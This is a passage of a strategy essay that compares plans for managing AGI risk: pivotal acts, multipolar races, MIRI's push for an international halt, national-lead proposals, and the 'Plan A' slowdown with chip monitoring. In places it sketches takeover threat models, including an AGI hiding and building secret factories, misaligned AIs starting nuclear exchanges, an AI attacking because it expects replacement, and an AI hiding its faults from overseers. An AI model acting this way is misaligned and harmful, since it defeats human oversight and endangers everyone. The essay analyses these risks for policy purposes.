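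The model also understates how hard the leader's job is. It includes only one rival, and an attack always succeeds if that rival has no defense, but a pivotal act has to stop every dangerous project. If there are five rivals and an attack has a 90% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others, the chance of disabling all five is 59%. A rival that survives can retaliate or start again from a backup.

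In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), AI safety researcher Seth Herd argues that a pivotal act would be "risky or bloody" if takeoff is gradual. He expects the first AGI to provide only fairly ordinary weapons, not tiny robots that melt GPUs. Its owners would have to hack into rival projects' computers, and then monitor the world closely enough to prevent new projects. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. A company's leaders might not have the nerve to try. A government would be more likely to try, but its attempt would also be more likely to start a war.

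Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, examines when anyone would need to strike first at all. He concludes that a preemptive act is necessary if powerful AIs can fight with some technology that meets both of these conditions:

- It favors attackers over defenders, or it favors the more intelligent side over the side with more resources.
- People can develop and use it cheaply or quietly.

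The second condition matters because the world can sometimes ban a weapon that is expensive and conspicuous. Nuclear weapons strongly favor the attacker, but they require scarce uranium and a complicated development program, and only about nine countries have them. Tyre thinks the world would have very little hope of limiting them if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

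He expects both conditions to hold because an attacker can choose the method. If defenders are secure against 99 kinds of attack, an intelligent attacker will use the hundredth. Even if defense has the advantage when AIs first become good at science and engineering, the next generation of AIs may invent something a few months later that gives attackers the advantage.

One of Tyre's readers objected that very few weapons in history have favored attackers so strongly. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to defeat it. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping, but winning in the Atlantic would not have won the war. Tyre was unsure how to answer, but suggested that attackers usually want to take something rather than destroy everything, and that people remember evenly matched conflicts because one-sided ones end quickly or never begin.

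This suggestion is a problem for a careful project, which wants to stop its rivals and leave everyone alive. An attacker who doesn't care what is left has more options. Steve Byrnes considered such attackers in a 2022 essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* As Herd describes it, the essay focuses on ruthless attacks by a misaligned AGI before society has strengthened its defenses, especially attacks that set off a full nuclear exchange. An AGI that could do this would not need to be stronger than anyone else's, because it would use weapons humans had already built. Herd considers this less likely than Byrnes does, because he expects developers to get AGI to follow instructions and the first groups that control it to avoid apocalyptic attacks.

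Tyre's conditions affect both whether a pivotal act is possible and whether anyone needs one. If attack is easy and effective, the leader may be able to disable its rivals, but they may also be able to disable the leader. If defense is easier, the leader can't overpower near-equal rivals, but it also has less reason to. The worst case is a weapon that, like nuclear weapons, destroys a great deal without preventing retaliation. An attacker could then wreck the world but not reliably stop anyone from building AGI.

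### If nobody acts

Suppose developers solve alignment, at least well enough for AGI to follow orders, and nobody attempts a pivotal act. Herd expects AGI to spread to more and more owners until one owner orders theirs to hide, improve itself and take over. That AGI could build robot factories in secret, underground or even away from Earth, and use them to make more computers and better weapons. An owner who attacked early enough could win before the others knew there was a conflict.

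Herd compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. Each AGI owner would be better off if nobody attacked, but anyone who waits may lose everything to someone who attacks first. This gives the most ruthless owners an advantage, so even aligned AGI could lead to extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

As with the leader's rivals in the earlier example, the more owners there are, the less likely they are to all refrain from attacking. If each independently refrains with probability 0.95, the probability that all do is 0.77 for five owners and 0.36 for twenty. These figures are for a single decision, and if each owner has a 5% chance of attacking every year, the chance that none attacks for five years is far lower.

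| Owners | All refrain once | All refrain for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 28% |
| 9 | 63% | 10% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.6% |

For twenty owners to be as safe as five, each would have to be about 98.7% reliable instead of 95%. The owners' decisions would not be independent, though, since an alarming accident might make all of them more careful. If they always made the same choice, the chance that they all held back would be 95% however many there were.

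The record of nuclear weapons shows that restraint can be much more reliable than 95% a year. Nine countries have had them for about twenty years, and none has used one in war during that time. If each had a 5% chance of doing so every year, the chance that none would have done so is about 1 in 10,000. But a nuclear power expects retaliation if it attacks, whereas Herd's argument depends on an attacker being able to hide until retaliation is no longer possible.

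Herd's argument is weakest where it requires a hidden project to outgrow everyone who stays in the open, with their factories, income and AIs, while avoiding anyone who is looking for it. Paul Christiano's objection to a single project outcompeting the whole world applies here too. A reader also suggested that Herd spell out how good early AGI would be at improving itself. Other people can probably find a project that needs large data centers for years, so his argument is much stronger if early AGI can improve quickly on a small amount of hardware.

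Two days after posting, Herd added that the danger now seemed so obvious to him that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before self-improving AGI had spread. In his argument, then, near-equal rivals make a pivotal act less likely to succeed but don't rule out an attempt, because the prospect of more rivals gives the first few owners of AGI a reason to try soon.

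### Holding a veto, and how much time it buys

Yudkowsky's veto assumed that nobody else had AGI when the leader acted, so the leader only had to prevent new projects. If several developers already have AGI, whichever one wins has to take it from the others and find any hidden copies. It must also keep watching the people who know how to build another, some of whom work for hostile governments.

In the discussion of Herd's essay, a reader noted that people use "pivotal act" both for gaining control of the world forever and for preventing anyone else from doing so for the foreseeable future. The second might be much easier, and it would be closer to what MIRI wanted, which was time to think. But the winner would have to keep blocking others until somebody found a better arrangement, and a winner among near-equal rivals would probably start with very little advantage.

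Even an act that shuts down every other project might gain little time, because time pressure can come from inside the winning group. Its members may have to decide quickly what goals to give a more powerful successor AI, perhaps because their arrangement is unstable or because one faction wants to launch its preferred design. They could then make a disastrous choice even with no competitors left. For example, if they had only a month to decide, they might miss a flaw in how the successor combines different people's wishes, even one that would be obvious once someone explained it.

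The act could still have been useful, since without it a careless rival might have killed everyone first. But how long the stable period lasts depends on the winners as well as the losers. A group of former rivals would be under extra pressure, because each member might fear that another was about to break the agreement.

The case for a single veto also assumes that one AGI is safer than many, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein dispute. They imagine that each superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If only one survives, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to ally with some of the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that endless conflict among the AIs could kill humans as bystanders. Their argument assumes that the AIs' values are independent, but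 developers that train similar models in similar ways might produce a population in which nearly all the AIs share a flaw.

### Several leaders acting together

A project two years ahead might have been able to ignore other people's objections, at least until a government intervened. A project with near-equal rivals needs them to agree, or at least not to interfere, and rivals who expect to lose everything have little reason to do either. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, and that even allies would worry about losing control of it. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Andrew Critch observed that successful AI laboratories did not seem to embrace the idea of forcibly shutting down all the others.

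Near-equal rivals can still agree to carry out a pivotal act together, and Yudkowsky never ruled this out. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he says that at least some of the top people at places like DeepMind and Anthropic seem to be the sort who "would rather coordinate than destroy the world". He is pessimistic about what happens after the technology spreads further. He advises anyone else who would rather coordinate to join whoever is in front and not be too picky, because even if outsiders end the world a year later, that is better than it ending immediately.

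Herd also has some hope that, if only a few groups have AGI and their values are similar, they could carry out a pivotal act together and use their AIs to watch for new projects. He mentions the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's idea that encryption might allow universal surveillance without a universal loss of privacy, but he doesn't know whether it would work. Herd hopes that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits widely enough to win over other governments.

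A coalition like this could replace the single leader in the timing condition. Its members would no longer race each other, so *L* would become the gap between the coalition and the first dangerous builder outside it. That gap is still short if only the top few companies join. In September 2026, eight developers in the United States and China had public models within about six months of the best, which is less than half the 15 months in the earlier example. The coalition would need to include nearly all of them, or their governments would have to hold back the ones that refused. If each of the eight independently had an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all of them joined would be 17%.

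This brings the coalition close to Critch's proposal for a process involving many institutions. The coalition keeps Yudkowsky's deadline and perhaps his use of AGI, but it can't rely on surprise or overwhelming power, and its members must trust each other.

### Defense, and the barrier that is still necessary

Rivals with similar AI may also make the world easier to defend. Tyre accepts that if his conditions don't hold, many relatively aligned AIs could defeat an attack by the most powerful one. But this works only if the strongest system is not too far ahead of the next and the AIs don't conspire. Near-equal developers meet the first requirement, which a developer with a two-year lead would not.

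The first hostile AIs may also be weaker than Yudkowsky assumed. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI expecting its developers to replace it within months might attack at the first opportunity, even if it would probably lose. Other AIs might attack because they overestimate their own abilities. People could then beat some of these AIs, and would have clear evidence of the danger before stronger ones appeared.

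The essay also argues that takeovers would tend to use a fairly definable set of routes, such as exploiting software flaws, manipulating people and seizing critical infrastructure, so defenders can prepare for them. Tyre would answer that a smarter attacker will look for a route that nobody has prepared for. Both may be right, since preparation works best against early, weaker AIs and less well against later ones that can invent new weapons.

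Some strategists now recommend preparing in this way instead of trying to win. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow the race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Neither strategy needs a large lead. But a country could be resilient against another country's weapons and still lack protection from an AI that its builders can't control.

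The world probably still needs some barrier against careless builders when several developers are level. The argument for a barrier rests on more and more groups becoming able to build dangerous AI, and it doesn't require a single leader. When developers are level, more groups reach that point at about the same time, so the world needs the barrier sooner. Anyone who wants AGI to enforce it also still has to align that AGI.

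The idea that one project could put up the barrier by itself did depend on a single leader, because that project would need better AI than anyone else had. Tyre allows that a country or a coalition of countries might put up the barrier instead. Abecassis would place it much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips and the data centers that concentrate them. A government can monitor these sites without its own AGI, but this only works while building dangerous AI still takes large amounts of specialized hardware.

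## 2023–2026: what proponents put in its place

MIRI's own research was meant to help make a pivotal act possible, but by the end of 2020 MIRI no longer expected it to. Since 2017 its researchers had been looking for new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the machine-learning methods everyone else used. This was step 8 of the 2017 outline and the only step MIRI was working on. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, started from a flawed theory, or taken on too hard a problem. The work was also moving too slowly. Soares thought it better to give up and try something else if the work wasn't going to affect the first AGI systems.

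MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and writing up its views. In a post by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, it then announced that it had changed course during 2023 (MIRI, 2024). It would now try to get the world's major governments to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. It would use publicity to support this aim and continue its research at a lower priority.

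### Why MIRI changed its mind

MIRI had always thought a worldwide agreement would be very hard to reach and enforce. It says that until recently it had therefore put much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation", a description that fits a pivotal act. It says this changed because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hopeful that people would listen to warnings.

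The second reason came from events in 2023. In March, Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader began by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

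Shorter timelines contributed to the first reason. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected, and suggested that somebody might build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that fall, the median forecast was nine years until AGI.

Bourgon doesn't list a growing number of AI developers among the reasons. Rivals still matter to the argument, since the problem is that AGI will spread. But MIRI's leading thinkers, Yudkowsky and Soares, would no longer have expected the plan to work even with few rivals. They believed that people should not try to align superintelligence at their present level of ability. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by running human minds as software, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. If that takes twenty years, a two-year lead is at least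 eighteen years too short, however many rivals the project has.

A reader of the announcement thought this too gloomy. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions, and compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they were sure that absolute rest existed. Einstein then made rapid progress without that assumption. The reader thought people might solve alignment within ten years, and perhaps much sooner. A MIRI staff member replied that without the premise that nobody would solve it in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". So the choice between research and a halt depended mainly on how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky had called a two-year lead adequate, which is a fifth of the reader's upper estimate.

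Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart wrote in a footnote that research was still what MIRI did best. She expected to achieve more by influencing decision makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

### A pivotal outcome without AGI

MIRI still wanted to end the acute risk period, but it now hoped governments would do this without AGI. This plan resembled what Andrew Critch had called a pivotal process, though it required one very large agreement, whereas Critch had imagined many smaller contributions.

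The timing condition changes as well. Let *N* be the time governments need to agree on a halt and put it into force, and *T* the time until somebody builds a dangerous AI. Let *H* be how long the halt then lasts, and *A*, as before, the time people need to solve alignment. A halt works if

*N* < *T* and *H* > *A*.

Under the agreement, alignment no longer has to be solved within the time one developer is ahead of the others. It also doesn't matter which developer is ahead, or whether its leaders can be trusted with a veto over everyone else's AI. But the agreement has to be in place before AI becomes dangerous, and it has to last until alignment is solved.

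In November 2025, MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power anyone can use to train AI. Because the parties wouldn't trust one another, they would track AI chips and check what the chips' owners use them for. The draft also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer. This ban is partly an answer to Yudkowsky's own argument in 2022 that restraint only delays disaster, because better algorithms would let people build dangerous AI with fewer chips. It is much less certain that inspectors could detect forbidden research by a few people with laptops than that they could find a data center.

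The draft lists some large drawbacks. Its signatories would give up useful AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk revealing secrets to inspectors. The United States would also give up its technological lead, which had made the plan possible in 2017 but which MIRI was willing to trade away by 2025.

MIRI recognized that governments might not yet be ready to stop AI development. Its fallback is an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring equipment that would let governments halt development quickly if they later decided to. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team compare this approach with three others and rate each for four dangers.

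| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Bad permanent regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| A US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments of each scenario, assuming it happens. A halt looks best partly because the table leaves out how hard it would be to achieve. They acknowledge that difficulty separately, and also that a halt would slow the benefits from AI and is "not a complete strategy", since somebody would still have to solve alignment afterward, which they think might take decades.

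The US national project is the closest of the four to the old plan. The government would race to build advanced AI and use it to gain control over AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher say it would have to keep its lead, avoid war, align its systems, turn better AI into a decisive advantage, and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. They consider some of these so difficult that they advise against trying. Bourgon, in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, also treats concentrated power as a worry separate from extinction. Anyone who could control a superintelligence would be enormously powerful, even if the AI never harmed anybody by accident.

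Yudkowsky and Soares took the case for a halt to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their online supplement includes a page called *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* (2025), which suggests whom to consult if readers need the views of somebody who runs an AI company. It names Demis Hassabis as the "least bad option" because he was the only one they had seen consistently keep his word. The page recommends him only as an adviser, and with low confidence, whereas in 2017 Yudkowsky had thought that Hassabis's company might be able to save the Earth if it met several further conditions.

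Replacing many conditions with a few can make a plan more likely to work. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes this point about Google's April 2025 safety plan. It lists eight conditions and notes that the plan fails if any one of them does. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold 43% of the time. A halt has fewer conditions, but one of them is a worldwide agreement, which nobody would give a 90% chance. MIRI's Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", and that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

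### A two-year lead for the United States

Leopold Aschenbrenner thought that a lead was still essential but that a country should hold it. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence well before China. They could then use their lead to impose safety rules on everyone else.

Aschenbrenner described a healthy lead as about two years and illustrated its military value with the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had roughly the same number of troops and tanks as Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a two-year lead equals twenty years of ordinary progress, about the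 coalition's advantage, while a two-month lead equals less than two years.

Kokotajlo had made a similar calculation in 2019 and later realized that a lead measured in time shrinks when everybody speeds up. The lead Aschenbrenner described would also shrink if China could keep using American discoveries. He thought it could, because security at American laboratories was so poor that stealing their key algorithms was "trivial". He therefore wanted the laboratories locked down immediately, which applies Yudkowsky's closure condition to a whole country's AI industry.

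The lead also gives the leader room for safety work. Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to be able to "cash in" part of it, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. A country two years ahead would still lead by eighteen months after such a pause, but he wrote that a country two months ahead has no margin and will almost certainly race.

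He called a treaty on safety "fanciful" while the race was close. If a few months' lead would be decisive, either side could win permanently by secretly breaking the agreement, and each would fear that the other was about to. He contrasted this with the arms control agreements of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. He thought the United States should instead offer China a deal once it was clear who would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules against spreading dangerous AI.

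This offer comes when China would have the strongest reason to attack. Aschenbrenner expected countries to have a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's computers before falling irreversibly behind. To prevent an attack, the United States would have to persuade China, in the short time before China lost the ability to respond, that it had lost and could trust the winner. But a promise of noninterference would give China little assurance if it came from a country that could destroy its nuclear forces.

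The two-year lead Aschenbrenner wanted has not appeared either. Chinese models are only about three to seven months behind American ones, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of the American lead. The American advantage in chips is much larger, and might produce a longer lead in models if the two countries stopped learning from each other.

Even a national project with a comfortable lead would need managers whom others could trust. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes some of the outside checks missing from Yudkowsky's 2017 document. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage, and another would plan for emergencies such as the theft of the model or a threat of military action. These checks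 could restrain the project's managers but would be less useful against a president and Congress who both wanted to win the race.

### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop powerful AI quickly, and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. It would use its AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by continuing to compete.

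Amodei wanted the coalition to have a clear advantage, even a temporary one, but did not say how many months or years ahead it had to be. Like Aschenbrenner, he expected the leader to use that advantage to get an agreement that its rivals would otherwise refuse. His version relies more on winning countries over one at a time, so the lead must last at least as long as the diplomacy. The measured gaps between American and Chinese models do not suggest that the lead would last for years.

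Barnett and Scher treat Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's proposals as sources for their US national project, although Amodei's coalition is broader. Their main objection, which applies to both proposals, is that a lead over China doesn't make AI any easier to align, and an American superintelligence that its builders can't control is as dangerous as a Chinese one. Racing for that lead also leaves less time to work on alignment.

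Amodei's proposal also does not rely on the single project that Yudkowsky wanted. A coalition of democracies would presumably include several competing AI companies, which are closer to one another in capability than any of them is to China. The coalition would have to stop these companies from racing one another before its lead over anyone else could give it time for safety work.

### Spending whatever lead there is

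Other writers have started from the lead that developers might actually have and asked what they could do with it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, ranked a series of plans in 2025 by how much political will there would be to carry them out. *The current bottleneck is political will* summarizes the two ends of his range. In Plan D, which is roughly the present world, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to get safety measures adopted. In Plan A, governments make a strong international agreement with real enforcement and slow AI down. He tentatively estimated the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A.

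The gap between those figures makes even a small chance of an agreement valuable. Each percentage point of probability moved from Plan D to Plan A lowers the total risk by 0.38 points. But if there is a 20% chance of Plan A and Plan D happens otherwise, the risk is still about 37%. Most of the improvement is credited to political will, partly because it allows more time for technical work. The numbers are one forecaster's judgment and rest on the assumption that the extra time would be enough.

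In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo uses the same letters for a president's options around 2029. Under his Plan D, American companies race through an intelligence explosion as fast as they can because they fear China will do so if they don't. Under Plan C, they still race China and hand more and more of the research to AI, but the government adds some guardrails and they use up "a little bit" of their lead.

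Plan C is much easier to adopt than a treaty because it doesn't require anyone outside the United States to agree, but it can't provide more time than the country's lead. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that three months was nowhere near enough for alignment. He expected it to take more than a year, and thought a decade probably wouldn't be enough for humans working alone. Researchers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some of the training, and a sufficiently capable AI might hide its faults until it no longer has to. On Kokotajlo's estimate, a country three to seven months ahead could use its entire lead and still have an unaligned system.

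### Giving the lead away

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, prefers a plan in which the leader lets its rivals catch up. On July 9, 2026, it published *AI 2040*, with Greenblatt among the six authors. The scenario describes what they think should happen and is explicitly not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They call this Plan A too.

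*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sets out its four principles:

- **Buy time.** Governments forbid the very rapid progress that would come from AI automating its own research.
- **Publish the research.** Developers reveal how they train and align their models and what is happening in their research data centers. Conversations with customers stay private.
- **Spread the technology.** Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability.
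- **Keep it reversible.** If the agreement collapses, the parties destroy the computers they have built since it began.

The second and third principles are close to the opposite of what MIRI wanted in 2017. In 2019, Kokotajlo had written about how a leading project might pull ahead by hoarding its discoveries, and Plan A would make that hoarding illegal. Developers would publish "everything but the model weights", as he told Axios in *First look*. A rival or a careless company could therefore learn exactly how to build the best system, but it would need many chips, and other people would be watching the chips.

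Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the United States and China would monitor AI chips. Very few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and the two governments can control nearly all of these companies directly or through close allies. Inspectors would ensure that new chips go only to licensed buyers. They would find existing chips by checking sales records and looking for data centers, which can use as much electricity as a power station produces. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way. The two countries would then move these chips into licensed data centers and inspect each other's. Some of the monitoring equipment does not exist yet and would take one or two years to get ready.

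If China hid the remaining 1.5%, it could use them to train a dangerous AI in secret. In a discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan estimated that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. The defender gave the project a 10% chance of secretly matching top human experts before 2040. Plan A only has to keep hidden projects so short of chips that they take longer than the open ones to solve alignment, whereas a pivotal act had to stop every dangerous project outright.

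The fourth principle lets each country do something like Yudkowsky's "melt all GPUs". Without it, both sides could stockpile huge numbers of chips during a long slowdown, and if the agreement then collapsed, they would race much faster than before. Each country would give the other a kill switch for its new data centers, or build them abroad, where the other could destroy them without bombing its home territory. American data centers might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The destruction would be legal, limited and agreed in advance, so nobody would need a superhuman AI to carry it out. A government might still refuse to give a rival a switch that could wreck much of its economy.

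The agreement would let AI keep improving until the mid-2030s, then pause it at about the level of the best human experts. Millions or billions of these AIs would work on alignment under tight security, and AIs from other companies would monitor them. When Richard Ngo suggested a smaller version of this in 2021, Yudkowsky objected that the work would be too dangerous for an AI to do. The pause doesn't remove that objection, but it would let researchers who notice something wrong stop without a rival overtaking them.

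One critic of the plan thought that nobody could stop at that level, because once millions of AIs were as capable as the best scientists, people would lose control no matter how many rules they had. The defender asked who would build the superintelligence if the legal computers were under constant inspection and the illegal ones were scarce. This is a good answer to the worry about a secret human project, but it is less reassuring about the AIs themselves, because the inspections would rely partly on other AIs of about the same ability.

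Plan A argues against a longer halt because the agreement would probably not last. Astral Codex Ten gives two examples: the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and New START, the last major nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. Hidden projects would also get closer to success each year, and better chips and algorithms would make them harder to find. The defender in the discussion put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040 at about 50%.

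If the deal starts in 2030 and its risk of failing is constant, a 50% risk over ten years is about 6.7% a year. The agreement would then have a 25% chance of lasting twenty years and a 13% chance of lasting thirty. MIRI thinks a halt may have to last for decades, so its proposal looks much worse on these numbers. But a complete halt might be more stable than a slowdown in which both countries keep building AI and their economies grow enormously. It would also avoid creating millions of expert AIs that somebody could misuse. The choice between a halt and a slowdown depends on whether those AIs could solve alignment in a few years. If they can't, Plan A allows the pause to continue, but the agreement would then have to last as long as one for a halt.

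### Who has to be ahead, and who has to agree

| Plan | Who must be ahead | By how much | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act (2017) | One careful project | Two years over everyone | Nobody outside the project |
| MIRI's halt | Nobody | No lead | The United States and China, then every country able to host a dangerous project |
| Situational Awareness | The United States and its allies | About two years over China | Allies at first, and China once it has lost |
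| Amodei's coalition | A group of democracies | A clear lead, with no figure | Members at first, then other countries one by one |
| Plan C | The United States | Longer than the slowdown | The US government |
| Plan A | Nobody, though the United States starts ahead | No lead | The United States and China, then others with major AI programs or chip industries |

Plans that rely less on one project being ahead generally require more consent from others. The plans from MIRI and the AI Futures Project don't require any lead, but they depend entirely on two rival governments agreeing to inspections that neither has accepted before.

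Those governments may not want the same agreement. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would accept Plan A because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, sees this as the reason the United States would refuse, since China would get American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. If the deal instead preserved a large American advantage, Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold China back. Better inspections don't solve this problem, because the two governments would still have to agree on the terms being inspected.

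The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, agrees that it would be hard to find terms both sides would accept, but notes that many peace agreements looked impossible for similar reasons until the pressure became strong enough. Kokotajlo's example is the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union planned operations together while Soviet agents were spying on the Manhattan Project. Those two countries were already at war with a common enemy, whereas governments would have to become equally convinced of the danger of AI before it had done comparable harm. Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen.

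A clear national lead makes consent harder to get because the leading country gives up more by agreeing to a tie, but also easier because that country can slow down first without immediately falling behind. This matters because Plan A may assume more time than is available. In its scenario, a president elected in 2028 makes the decision. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project had published a forecast titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If that forecast is right, one or two years of work on monitoring equipment might not be finished before the equipment is needed.

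Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for this in August 2026, and he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. One measure he favors would require companies to use perhaps 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research. He expects an American slowdown to slow China as well, because much of China's progress depends on American work.

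The time this would gain depends on whether he is right about China. Suppose China is six months behind and the United States halves its pace. If China keeps its old pace, it catches up in 12 months. By then the United States has made only six months' worth of progress, so it has gained six months for safety work. If half of China's progress comes from copying American advances, China slows to three-quarters of its old pace and takes 24 months to catch up, which doubles the gain to 12 months. The slowdown could continue indefinitely without an agreement only if all of China's progress came from copying American advances.
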